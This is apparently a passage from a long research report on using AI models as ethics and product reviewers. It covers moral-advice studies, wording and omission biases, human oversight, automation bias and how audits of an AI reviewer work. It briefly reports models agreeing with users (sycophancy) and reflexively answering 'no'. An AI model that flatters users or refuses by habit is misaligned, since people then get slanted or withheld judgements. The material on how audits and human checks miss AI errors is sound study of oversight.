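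Every AI report raised between six and nine issues, most often eight. Hey and colleagues suspect that this number reflects the usual length of chatbot answers more than anything about the proposal. If they are right, an AI reviewer would also raise about eight concerns about a harmless survey, where a good reviewer might raise none, and the survey's authors would soon learn to skim them.

### Weighing a risk

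Hey and colleagues checked which issues a report raised, and Grohmann checked whether EthicAlly found the planted problem. Neither measured whether the AI system reached the right overall verdict. EthicAlly did judge the hospital study unacceptable in its current form, and most ethicists would probably agree. But that case is easy, because the hospital can send another interviewer and lose almost nothing. The spinal fluid study is harder because its risk is part of the procedure, so a reviewer has to decide whether the knowledge is worth the risk.

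The Animals in Science Committee listed possible uses for AI, including an initial harm-benefit analysis and simpler tasks such as screening applications against criteria. A harm-benefit analysis weighs the animals' suffering against what the research might achieve. The committee endorsed none of these uses and advised the government to investigate first.

Research funding offers some indirect evidence, since reviewers of grant proposals also have to judge a plan as a whole. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, Thorne, James and colleagues (2026) damaged six real proposals to a British research council in 42 ways, such as inflating a budget or removing the justification for a cost, to see whether AI reviewers would criticise the damage. The AI reviewers readily found places where parts of a proposal no longer matched, but largely missed faults that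 made the proposal unclear. People with experience of reviewing for the council found most of the AI comments valid, but thought they focused more on checking compliance than on judging the proposal as a whole.

Thorne and colleagues also tried to imitate an expert panel. Five AI reviewers took different roles, including an "Ethics Assessor" and a "Methodological Sceptic", then ranked one another's reviews and passed them to a chair. The panel did no better than a single AI reviewer reading the whole proposal once, and reading the proposal section by section worked better than either. Members of a human committee differ in experience and knowledge, and telling an AI to play a sceptic may not reproduce much of that difference.

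The models were small enough to run on a single graphics processor because the proposals were too confidential to send to an outside company. Larger models might have judged better. But ethics committees also handle confidential applications, so some would have to use small models too.

### The trouble with using a committee as the yardstick

To test how well their AI system weighs ethical considerations, Porsdam Mann and colleagues propose, as part of its testing, comparing its decisions with a committee's. But committees disagree with one another, so an AI reviewer that agrees with one may disagree with another about the same study. Fukataki and colleagues cite reports that committees in different countries vary considerably in the changes they demand and how long they take. They attribute this variation to different readings of the same ethical standards and a shortage of experts.

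A test that measures how often AI reviewers agree with a committee can rank a flawed reviewer above a flawless one. Suppose that yes-or-no decisions about studies have right answers and that a committee gets 80% of them right. A flawless AI reviewer would agree with the committee 80% of the time. An AI reviewer that copied the committee exactly would agree 100% of the time, but 20% of its decisions would be wrong.

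Competent people can raise quite different issues, as the two ethicists in Hey and colleagues' study did, although they were individuals and not committees. The philosophy professor raised ten issues and the other ethicist five, with only three in common. Every AI report shared at least five issues with the professor's, so by this measure the AI reports were closer to the professor's than the other ethicist's was. That doesn't make the models better reviewers than the other ethicist, whose shorter list had fewer chances to match.

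The institution's own review board gave a third human opinion, approving the proposal as exempt from full review once its staff were satisfied with the precautions. If a tester treated that decision as correct, an AI reviewer that demanded major changes would be marked wrong, even if either ethicist would have agreed with it.

Agreement with ethics committees is also a poor target when the committees review proposals badly. Mori and colleagues worry that some reviews are a formality in which nobody offers an ethical opinion about protecting participants. An AI reviewer that matched such a committee would approve almost everything.

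There are better ways to test an AI reviewer. Several committees could review the same applications independently, and testers could check whether the AI system's decisions fell within the committees' range. Where the committees all agreed, a different decision from the AI system would be a fairly clear sign of error. To find out what the system misses, testers could plant faults in real applications, as Thorne and colleagues did with grants, and include sound applications to count false alarms.

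Experts should set the correct answers before they see the AI system's output. At Boehringer Ingelheim, the experts worked out the answers for the second set of forms at the same time as they compared them with the system's. If the system's output swayed them, the published accuracy is too high.

### Newer models and live use

The reviewer models named in these studies all date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models are generally more capable, and some of the weaknesses described here have probably shrunk. The generic advice that Mori and colleagues got from ChatGPT-3.5 already looks dated next to EthicAlly's report on the hospital study. But a newer model doesn't always help. Amugongo and colleagues found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 about equally accurate overall. Their results improved later, when they kept GPT-4.1 but rewrote its instructions after studying its mistakes. That work required experts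 who knew the right answers.

Newer models should improve most at extracting information from proposals and checking for omissions, where developers can count and correct errors. Improvement at weighing ethical considerations is harder to produce and detect until testers have a better standard than one committee's decisions.

Some of these systems have been used outside the laboratory. Boehringer Ingelheim's experts carried out the second round of testing during their routine work and could correct every answer. They were checking permission to reuse data, not whether a trial should take place. Grohmann put a test version of EthicAlly online that researchers can use to improve a proposal before submitting it to a committee. The Animals in Science Committee thinks it very likely that some applicants for British animal research licences already use chatbots.

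If many applicants run their proposals through a chatbot and fix everything it finds before applying, a committee that uses a similar model to review the applications will find few problems with it. The remaining problems will mostly be ones that such models miss, so the committee's members will have to find them by reading the applications themselves.

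## How AI performs on moral dilemmas and advice

The claim that AI can match a human ethicist rests mainly on studies in which people rated short pieces of moral advice or argument, not on tests with research proposals. Three studies, all of OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024, supply most of the evidence. In each, readers liked the AI's text at least as much as the human's. Other researchers have tested whether a model gives the same verdict when they reword a case, with less favorable results.

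### Comparisons with human writers

Two of the studies used letters to "The Ethicist", Appiah's column in the *New York Times*. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) found that Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* reports that 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas, and that nuance was the only quality on which GPT-4o and Appiah did not differ significantly. In a separate experiment, 501 American adults rated explanations of moral judgements by an older model, GPT-3.5-turbo, slightly above those by other members of the public.

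Terwiesch and Meincke collected their ratings in 2023, and the peer-reviewed version appeared as *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026). The researchers showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example of his style, then had it answer 20 letters that the newspaper had published after the model's release. The raters were 100 people recruited online, 69 business students and 17 experts, mostly academics and some clergy. None of them knew who had written which advice.

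Some raters scored single pieces of advice for usefulness on a seven-point scale. GPT-4's average was 0.11 points higher than Appiah's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Other raters saw both answers to a letter and chose the more useful one. Raters recruited online chose GPT-4's answer 59.6% of the time, experts 55.5% and business students 51.3%. Only the online group's result differed clearly from an even split.

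The third study involved no ethicist. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 and a class of undergraduates explained in a few sentences why certain acts were or were not wrong. The acts ranged from robbing a man at gunpoint to wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. The researchers picked the best student answer on each act and paired it with GPT-4's first attempt. They analysed the answers of 286 of the 299 American adults who completed the survey.

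Those raters thought GPT-4's passages more intelligent, fair and trustworthy than the students', but no more compassionate. Across all ten qualities, the typical rater favoured GPT-4 in about 1.4 more of the ten pairs than they favoured the student. This preference is consistent but not overwhelming, and it concerns who explains a verdict better, since hardly anyone needs help deciding whether armed robbery is wrong.

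### Whether readers recognise good advice

All three studies measure how good the advice seems to its readers. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that a rater who reads quickly may reject an answer that Appiah had thought about long and earnestly. He considered it wrong-headed to trust the average opinion of casual raters over Appiah's judgement.

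A second article, Scientific American's *Please Don't Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT*, adds that people tend to follow advisers who seem expert but may not be. It also warns that advice with plenty of moral justification can be especially persuasive, because moral claims feel more like facts than opinions do. According to The Decoder, GPT-4o's advice contained more moral and more positive language than Appiah's, which could explain part of its lead. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a published reply to Aharoni and colleagues, gives a similar explanation in its title.

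A later experiment by Meincke and colleagues shows that people's ratings of advice depend on more than its content. They showed 423 people the same pairs of answers and told half of them which answer came from ChatGPT. Those people chose the AI's answer 46.8% of the time, while people who saw no labels chose it 53.7% of the time. Labeling the answers lowered the AI's share by about seven percentage points, roughly as much as GPT-4's lead over an even split in the first experiment.

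The best reply to Marcus is that one study did include experts. Meincke and colleagues recruited them because laypeople might miss subtle flaws in a model's reasoning, and the experts did not prefer Appiah's answer. But only 11 experts chose between the two answers, and the margin of error around their 55.5% runs from about 34% to 75%, which is compatible with a strong preference for either adviser. The experts also judged how useful the answers were, not whether they were correct, and none of the three studies checked how the advice turned out for anyone who took it.

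The correctness of AI moral advice is hard to measure because ethicists disagree with one another, and so do ethics committees. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a medical ethicist's verdicts how to advise doctors. It needed one definite answer for each training case, so it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed. A study that averages many people's ratings gets a single number without resolving the disagreement among them.

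A few experts and many laypeople found nothing obviously wrong with GPT-4's advice. This is some evidence in its favour, since a system with terrible judgement would probably have done worse, but it is weak evidence that the system can be trusted with a decision.

### One case in two wordings

Researchers can test a model's consistency without knowing the right answer. If the model approves of an act but disapproves when the description is reworded without changing its meaning, at least one verdict is wrong.

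404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* describes a dilemma in which you are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. A typical language model answers "no" when asked whether you should leave the meeting to help. It also answers "no" when asked whether you should stay in the meeting rather than help, which contradicts its first answer. Someone who asked only once would get clear advice without knowing that it depended on the phrasing.

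The article is based on *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, a 2025 paper by Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The researchers gave the same problems to people and to four models: GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. Two experiments tested the effect of wording, with 474 and 491 human participants, and the second used everyday dilemmas from Reddit. On the Reddit dilemmas, people's answers shifted by an average of 4.6 percentage points between a question and its reverse, according to 404 Media. The models' answers shifted by between 9.8 and 33.7 points, mostly towards "no".

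The models also had a strong omission bias, a preference for doing nothing over acting. People have a weaker form of this bias. It was clearest in problems about helping others, such as whether to stay in a job you hate because the work benefits many people. The human participants chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it required none.

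Both biases would cause problems in a product reviewer. Suppose the reviewer tends to answer "no". If the form for the location feature asks "Should this feature launch?", the company delays a feature that may be fine. If the form asks "Should we block this feature?", the same tendency lets it through. Omission bias would favour whichever outcome the company had made the default, which is launching if a launch is already scheduled.

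The biases seem to come from the training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, reports that Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version showed both biases strongly. The version without that training did not, and neither did a version trained on data from psychology experiments. Developers commonly train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and Maier told Dolan that such ratings are not enough to detect these problems. People who rate a model's answer, including the raters who compared GPT-4 with Appiah, can't see how the model would have answered the opposite question.

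Other tests of earlier models had similar results. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tended to answer "no" whether that meant agreeing or disagreeing. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's moral choices. They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements did not hold up.

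### Whether newer models are steadier

The models that Cheung and colleagues tested are now old. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten newer models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families on 20 well-known dilemmas, in about 1.35 million trials. The dilemmas included assisted dying and sacrificing one person to save others.

A model's "no" can reflect its verdict on the act, a bias towards the word "no", or a bias towards the last option. Huang separated these by varying whether the question was about approving or opposing the act, which option came first, and whether the options were "yes" and "no" or neutral labels such as A and B. The resulting bias scores run from −1 to +1, where 0 means that the factor made no difference and either extreme means that it determined every answer.

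With extended reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 when Huang reversed the question. Most of that score came from a bias towards the word "no" (−0.70), and the rest from a bias towards the option printed last (−0.21). With neutral labels and balanced order, the model barely favoured either verdict (+0.04).

GPT-5.6-Luna, also without extended reasoning, had the opposite problem. With neutral labels, it had a pull of +0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed. It leaned towards approving an act when asked about approval and towards opposing the same act when asked about opposition. Yet reversing the question produced a score of only −0.08, which looks like a clean result. A company that chose its AI reviewer by reversing a few yes-or-no questions would have ranked Luna well above Sonnet 4.5 and missed Luna's main fault.

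Huang ran the ten models in 23 settings and found at least one measurable bias in every setting. Claude Opus 5 had almost none at its highest reasoning level but several with reasoning off. Newer models were not consistently less biased than older ones. Huang did not set out to compare models with people, so the nearest human benchmark is still the 4.6-point shift that Cheung and colleagues measured, although they used different dilemmas and a different scale.

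The rest of Huang's results are more encouraging. When the models rated each course of action on a numerical scale, their positions stayed fairly steady across 24 versions of the question. The spread was 0.10 to 0.21, compared with yes-or-no biases as large as 0.9. Huang also let the models state their decisions in free text and had a second model classify them. Classifiers from two companies agreed on 99.3% of the decisions that both scored, and the decisions broadly matched the numerical ratings.

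This suggests that much of the inconsistency comes from the yes-or-no format, and that the models have fairly stable positions, at least on famous dilemmas. An AI reviewer that writes out its conclusion should therefore be more dependable than one that only selects "approve" or "reject". A company can check this by putting the same feature to the reviewer in several forms, although a reviewer that answers consistently may still hold a bad position.

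An AI reviewer's advice can also change when the company updates the software. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* presents evidence that ChatGPT's advice on two famous ethical dilemmas, including the trolley problem, became more utilitarian from one version to the next, meaning more favorable to harming one person to help several. Product reviews involve similar trade-offs. Location sharing, for example, helps many teenagers get home safely but exposes a few to stalkers. A new model might give less weight to those few than the old one did, which would change the company's standards without anyone deciding to change them.

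### Agreement with the user

Huang's questions gave no hint of the questioner's opinion, but a product team's submission usually suggests what the team thinks, because the team wants to launch. Models tend to agree with the people they are talking to, which researchers call sycophancy.

There is less direct evidence on moral cases than on wording or omission. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) tests how adding a tag question such as "right?" affects 106 language models, but the models judged papers, not moral dilemmas. The tag made a large difference for some models and some forms of the question, and little or none for others. Because the results vary so much, they are little help in predicting how a particular AI reviewer would respond to a sentence like "we consider this a low-risk update to the map". To find out, the company would have to submit the same feature with and without the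 sentence.

Teams might learn to exploit the habit even without meaning to. If confident submissions come back with fewer requirements, people will write confident submissions.

### Whose moral views the models reflect

An AI reviewer also needs to know what would hurt people who live differently from its makers. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, reports on a study in which models overestimated the moral concerns of people in Western nations and underestimated those of people in other cultures. The comparisons with Appiah could not have revealed this, because Dillion and colleagues used American raters and the letters came from readers of a New York newspaper.

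Suppose a photo app automatically brings up old photographs on their anniversaries. A reviewer with mainly Western assumptions might flag the risk of upsetting the recently bereaved and suggest an option to hide certain people. In many Aboriginal communities in Australia, showing images of someone who has died can be a serious breach of custom. A language model probably knows this and could explain it if asked, but a reviewer has to raise it unprompted and treat it as more than a minor point.

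Models can also misjudge people's moral opinions. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a comparison of two OpenAI models, the newer being GPT-4o, with 940 people who rated 60 situations. The models' predictions rose and fell with the human ratings but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. The models rated bad actions as worse than people did, and good or neutral ones as better. A reviewer with that tendency might rank harms in the right order but exaggerate the serious ones and let mild ones pass, such as a teenager watching her friends gather without her.

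Predicting opinion differs from judging what is right, and an ethicist may have good reason to disagree with the public. But a reviewer has to predict how people will react to a feature before judging how it will affect them.

### Testing for competence instead of plausible answers

Several groups proposed better tests in 2026. The most prominent proposal is a *Nature* paper by Haas and colleagues, some of them from Google DeepMind. UAB, the American university where one co-author works, describes it as a roadmap for evaluations that could show moral competence, which existing tests do not. As *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) explains, a competent model not only gives acceptable answers but gives them for morally appropriate reasons. A model that merely imitates the form of moral reasoning may have no stable commitments behind it. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile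 problem.

A model that has read many articles about teenagers and location sharing might warn that the location feature could enable stalking without understanding why. To check, a tester could describe a fitness app that publishes its users' running routes, without mentioning teenagers or friends. A stalker could use those routes in much the same way. The tester could then describe an app that lets teenagers share the location of a lost umbrella. A competent reviewer would repeat most of the warning for the fitness app and drop most of it for the umbrella app.

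*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes two other difficulties that Haas and colleagues raise. Moral judgements depend on many interacting considerations, so testers can't easily tell which one drove an answer. A model can also answer from several incompatible moral standpoints, which makes it hard to say what its own view is.

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* proposes testing a model for coherence before comparing it with people. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) examines one sign of coherence, transitivity. If an AI reviewer puts safety above privacy and privacy above convenience, it should also put safety above convenience. If it doesn't, its verdict on a feature may depend on which two values the team mentions.

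*Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers evaluate moral reasoning, notes that most tests check whether models share people's broad values, while few check whether they can apply moral principles to particular cases. Product review consists largely of applying principles in this way. Two reviewers may both value privacy, for example, and still disagree about whether a parent's permission is enough to track a fifteen-year-old.

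*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) argues that recent papers have overstated the models' failures. In its comparison, leading models listed what a good moral analysis of a case should cover, and their lists included 83% to 89% of the considerations that people had listed. That is a strong result, and the models may have included things that the people overlooked. How much the missing 11% to 17% matters depends on whether the models left out minor points about fairness or something as important as the former boyfriend.

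Results like these are hard to combine with other findings. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* points out that tests define moral competence differently and so reach different conclusions about the same abilities. A company has to decide what its AI reviewer is for before it can judge whether the reviewer is competent.

### Finding a problem that nobody has described

Terwiesch told Scientific American that AI ethics checkers may become as common as spellcheckers. A spellchecker is useful because it finds mistakes the writer hasn't noticed. The people who write to Appiah have already noticed the problem, and they explain who is involved and what troubles them, so the adviser only has to say what to do. But a product reviewer starts from a specification that may not mention the harm.

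Some researchers have begun to test this skill, which they call moral sensitivity. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues criticise the field for relying too heavily on prepackaged moral scenarios. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar object to its focus on whether models match human judgements. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) partly addresses the first criticism with an automated method that alters moral cases in ways that should make no moral difference and checks whether models still identify the same relevant features. The eight models tested changed how many features they listed, but the content of their lists stayed much the same.

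That is useful for a reviewer that has to read long, cluttered documents. If the specification mentions on page 40 that blocked users stay on the map for 24 hours, a model of this kind has a fair chance of picking it out. But the test included the relevant facts in the text, so it does not show whether the models would identify someone like the former boyfriend if the text did not mention him.

A closer test would use the original specifications of real products, some of which later harmed people in ways their makers had not foreseen. The products would have to be newer than the model's training data, since otherwise its answers might draw on reports of the harm. Testers would give the same specifications to the model and to experienced human reviewers, and ask both only what could go wrong.

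## Whether human checks on an AI reviewer catch its errors

Most defenders of automated review rely on people to catch harms an AI reviewer misses. Researchers have tested how well people notice a machine's mistakes, but mostly with doctors, judges, bank staff and people paid to check data, and rarely with ethics reviewers.

### Automation bias

People tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which psychologists call automation bias. The strength of this bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it. An executive who approves the location feature because the AI reviewer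 listed no serious risks makes an error of omission.

People catch some kinds of error much more often than others. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people in the United States to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves and made some of them wrong. Participants caught 82% of the typos, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of the figures from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules for what counted, although those rules were printed on every screen.

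Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, but they also rejected more correct figures. Because everyone saw AI suggestions, the experiment doesn't show how well people would have done without them. Still, an AI reviewer that files the location feature under "small map update" has made the kind of error participants usually missed, since its report may be spelled correctly and match the specification.

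People trained to evaluate AI output can still miss its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. All of them had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, while the doctors who received only sound recommendations scored 84.9%. If the errors lowered scores only on the three flawed cases, the gap on those cases was about twice the gap between these averages. About 70% of each group consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician.

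That trial had no group working without AI, but *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals that compared their accuracy with a baseline. Correct AI advice made them far more likely to decide correctly, but wrong advice made them less accurate than the baseline.

Experience gives people some protection against an AI's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

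*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence for it was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs than when online workers did tasks in which they had no stake. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment were almost impossible to tell apart from those of doctors who had not, which suggests that the doctors weren't simply copying it. But those doctors also met the patient, while someone who checks an AI reviewer's verdict on a feature may have only the product team's form, the same information the AI reviewer had.

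Ethical review is harder to check than the tasks in these experiments. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking an answer is easier than working it out alone. A person can check an AI reviewer's finding that a deletion rule applies by looking up the rule, which takes a minute. But the only way to check its finding that a feature has no serious risks is to look for risks, which means doing the review again.

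Serious errors are also rarer in practice than in experiments. The researchers made half of the recommendations given to the doctors wrong, and 12 of the last 40 mammogram suggestions. A good AI reviewer might make one serious mistake in a thousand reviews. Someone who checked 20 of its reviews a day would see a serious mistake about once every ten weeks, after agreeing with the AI 999 times.

### Peer review at ICML 2026

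Peer review of research papers resembles ethical review more closely than mammography does, since reviewers have to judge a long document and competent people often disagree. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which received more than 24,000 papers. One rule banned reviewers from using language models, while a looser rule let them use the models to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper. Among papers whose authors accepted either rule, the researchers randomly moved 1,686 to reviewers under the ban and compared them with 15,191 that stayed under the looser rule.

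The rule had almost no effect on acceptance rates or scores. The conference accepted 27.0% of the papers under the ban and 26.5% of the others, with average scores of 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6, respectively. Reviews under the looser rule were about 7% longer.

This is reassuring about limited assistance, but it is weak evidence on whether people catch an AI system's mistakes. The averages would also stay the same if bad advice got some good papers rejected and a similar number of weak ones accepted. Many reviewers also broke the rules. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of those under the ban said they had used a language model, and 36.5% of those under the looser rule reported at least one forbidden use. One reviewer admitted to sometimes being "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment". A company that tells staff to use AI only for summaries should expect some of them to let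 it influence their judgments too.

Among reviewers who used a language model, 83.7% said they had checked its output very or extremely carefully. But people are poor judges of their own care, and even careful reading misses a lot. Kim and colleagues mention an earlier experiment at a major machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that the researchers had inserted in a paper. A person who reads the whole document without AI can therefore also be a weak safeguard.

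### Green's argument about false assurance

Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues that laws rely on human oversight of algorithms without evidence that it works. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022) surveys 41 policies that require such oversight. He found that people mostly can't do what the policies ask, such as recognising when an algorithm is wrong. Yet the policies make faulty or controversial algorithms look acceptable, because a person's presence gives officials and the public "a false sense of security".

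He proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve that justification before the agency could adopt the algorithm. Before relying on its auditors, a company following this approach would test whether they catch mistakes. Meta has only told the public that it has auditors.

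Later research supports much of Green's first claim. In an experiment reported by EU Policy Lab (2025), human resources and banking professionals were as likely to follow advice from a discriminatory AI system as from one designed to be fair, perhaps partly because discrimination is hard to see in a single case. An analyst can detect it by comparing thousands of decisions, but a banker who sees the system reject one woman's loan application can't tell whether it would have accepted a man with the same finances.

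Research on judges shows that people do not always defer to a machine. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, notes that the first randomised trial of a risk score for defendants produced a null result, with judges following its recommendations 70% of the time. Several later studies found that judges often override such recommendations. In one of them, some judges outperformed the algorithm, apparently by using information it did not have. Other judges did worse than the algorithm, and a policy that requires only "a human" reviewer could result in either kind being chosen.

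Regulators have partly accepted Green's criticism. The European Union's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), warns that simply adding a human to an automated process does not ensure better outcomes and should not be used to deflect accountability. It concludes that organisations need to structure human oversight carefully. This remedy is milder than Green's because it still relies mainly on human oversight and tries to make it effective.

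### What a random audit can find

The following numbers are invented, but they show how much a random audit is likely to find.

Suppose a company carries out 30,000 reviews a year and automates 90% of them, or 27,000. If 1% of the automated reviews involve a serious risk, that is 270 reviews. If the AI reviewer misses the risk in 10% of these, it misses 27 serious risks a year.

If auditors read a random 2% of the automated reviews, or 540, each miss has a 98% chance of falling outside the sample. The chance that all 27 do is 0.98^27, or about 58%. If auditors read 10%, or 2,700 reviews, that chance falls to about 6%, but the sample would still contain fewer than three of the 27 misses on average.

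If the auditors recognise only half of the misses they read, the chance of finding none rises to 76% for the 2% audit and 25% for the 10% audit.

A clean audit is therefore weak evidence that the AI reviewer works well. If the reviewer missed 54 serious risks instead of 27, a 2% audit would still include none of them about one year in three. A manager could truthfully report "540 reviews audited, no serious errors found" and still give the false assurance that Green describes.

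None of this shows that the company should have kept its human reviewers. If they would have missed 20% of the 270 serious risks, 54 would have got through, twice as many as with the AI reviewer, even if the audit found nothing. With different miss rates, the human reviewers could have missed fewer than the AI.

### One blind spot in every review

An AI reviewer's mistakes may all be of the same kind, and this matters as well as how many it makes. Suppose a company plans 40 features a year that reveal a user's location, and the AI reviewer never considers the risk from former partners. All 40 would get through with that risk unexamined. If ten people shared the work equally and three of them had the same blind spot, about 12 would get through, and the other seven might mention the risk to their colleagues. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research that found this difference in data labelling,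 where errors were more systematic when people corrected a machine's suggestions and more random when they worked alone.

Adding a second AI reviewer may not help much. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave AI judges 5,003 rating tasks on texts that people had already rated, such as essays and chatbot replies. One judge, Jev, is a fast model that returns only probabilities. On the errors about which Jev was most confident, three language models from different companies gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time. If their errors had been unrelated to Jev's, they would have done so about 50.3% of the time. More expensive models from the same companies repeated the errors. "Wrong" means different from the human ratings, so some of the agreement may be because the human raters followed conventions that the models weren't told about.

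*Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites evidence that a different model can find errors that a reviewer running on the same model misses, although the second model's ability matters as much as its independence.

One advantage of repeated errors is that a company can correct them all at once. After discovering the blind spot about former partners, it could change the AI reviewer's instructions and rerun all 40 reviews that afternoon. Teaching ten people to ask about former partners takes longer, and some of them will forget.

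A shared cause also makes an audit more valuable. If the 27 misses in the invented example all had one cause, a 10% audit would have a 94% chance of including at least one, and finding it could lead the company to the other 26. If each miss had a separate cause, the same audit would uncover only two or three. But an audit helps only if the auditor doesn't overlook the same problems as the AI reviewer, and people who read its reports all day may come to look only for the kinds of harm it mentions.

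### Checks that could work better

A company can test how well people catch an AI reviewer's errors by planting wrong verdicts among those they check. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) used this method with 12 people who had teaching experience. The participants first scored 12 teaching videos on their own, then saw an AI system's scores and could revise theirs. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale, which left 26 usable planted errors.

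In a randomly chosen pair of one planted error and one sound score, participants' ratings would show less agreement with the error about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their checks were far from dependable, even though the researchers had told them to verify the AI's scores and had kept only errors that anyone could confirm from the video. The participants' own scores still became more accurate with the AI's help.

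Planting cases with known errors would also make errors less rare for the people checking the AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends including such cases in overseers' training. It adds that overruling the system should not harm anyone's career, which it would if the company judged checkers by how many cases they closed. Even a little extra effort can affect how often people reject an AI's output. Beck and colleagues' participants rejected fewer figures when they had to supply the right one. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. Checkers will often accept the AI's verdict if accepting it takes one click and rejecting it requires a page of reasons.

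Auditors can also sample more of the cases where errors are likely. For *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether language models uphold research integrity, three people checked 1,000 responses that AI judges had already assessed, 200 for each of five ways of phrasing a request. The AI judges agreed with the human majority about 91% of the time overall, but least often on covert requests, where the people also disagreed most with one another. An audit of mainly straightforward requests would have made the judges look better than they were.

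In the invented example, suppose 18 of the 27 misses fall among the 1,350 features that involve teenagers, location or contact with strangers. Auditors who read all 1,350, or 5% of the automated reviews, would read all 18. A random sample of the same size would contain one or two misses. The company might guess wrongly about where the AI reviewer is weak, so it would still need a small random sample of everything else. Sampling the AI reviewer's least confident cases would also help, but it would leave out confident mistakes like those that other models repeated after Jev.

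Auditors will probably catch more if they review a feature before seeing the AI's verdict. *Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that people rely on AI less when they have to decide first. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), three human raters assessed 50 answers without seeing any of the machine verdicts, because AI judges that share errors can agree with one another and still be wrong. If auditors in the invented example reviewed the 1,350 features from scratch and overlooked 20% of serious risks, they would catch about 14 of the 18 that the AI missed. If they started from the AI's verdict and caught only 31%, as Beck and colleagues' participants did with the hardest errors, they would catch five or six.

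The company should keep the verdict the auditor reached before reading the AI's, and investigate any disagreement between the two. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people who had already made a guess moved it towards GPT-3.5's answer after talking to that older model. There was no evidence that they ended up more accurate than the model alone. An auditor who can quietly revise her verdict after reading the AI's may do the same.

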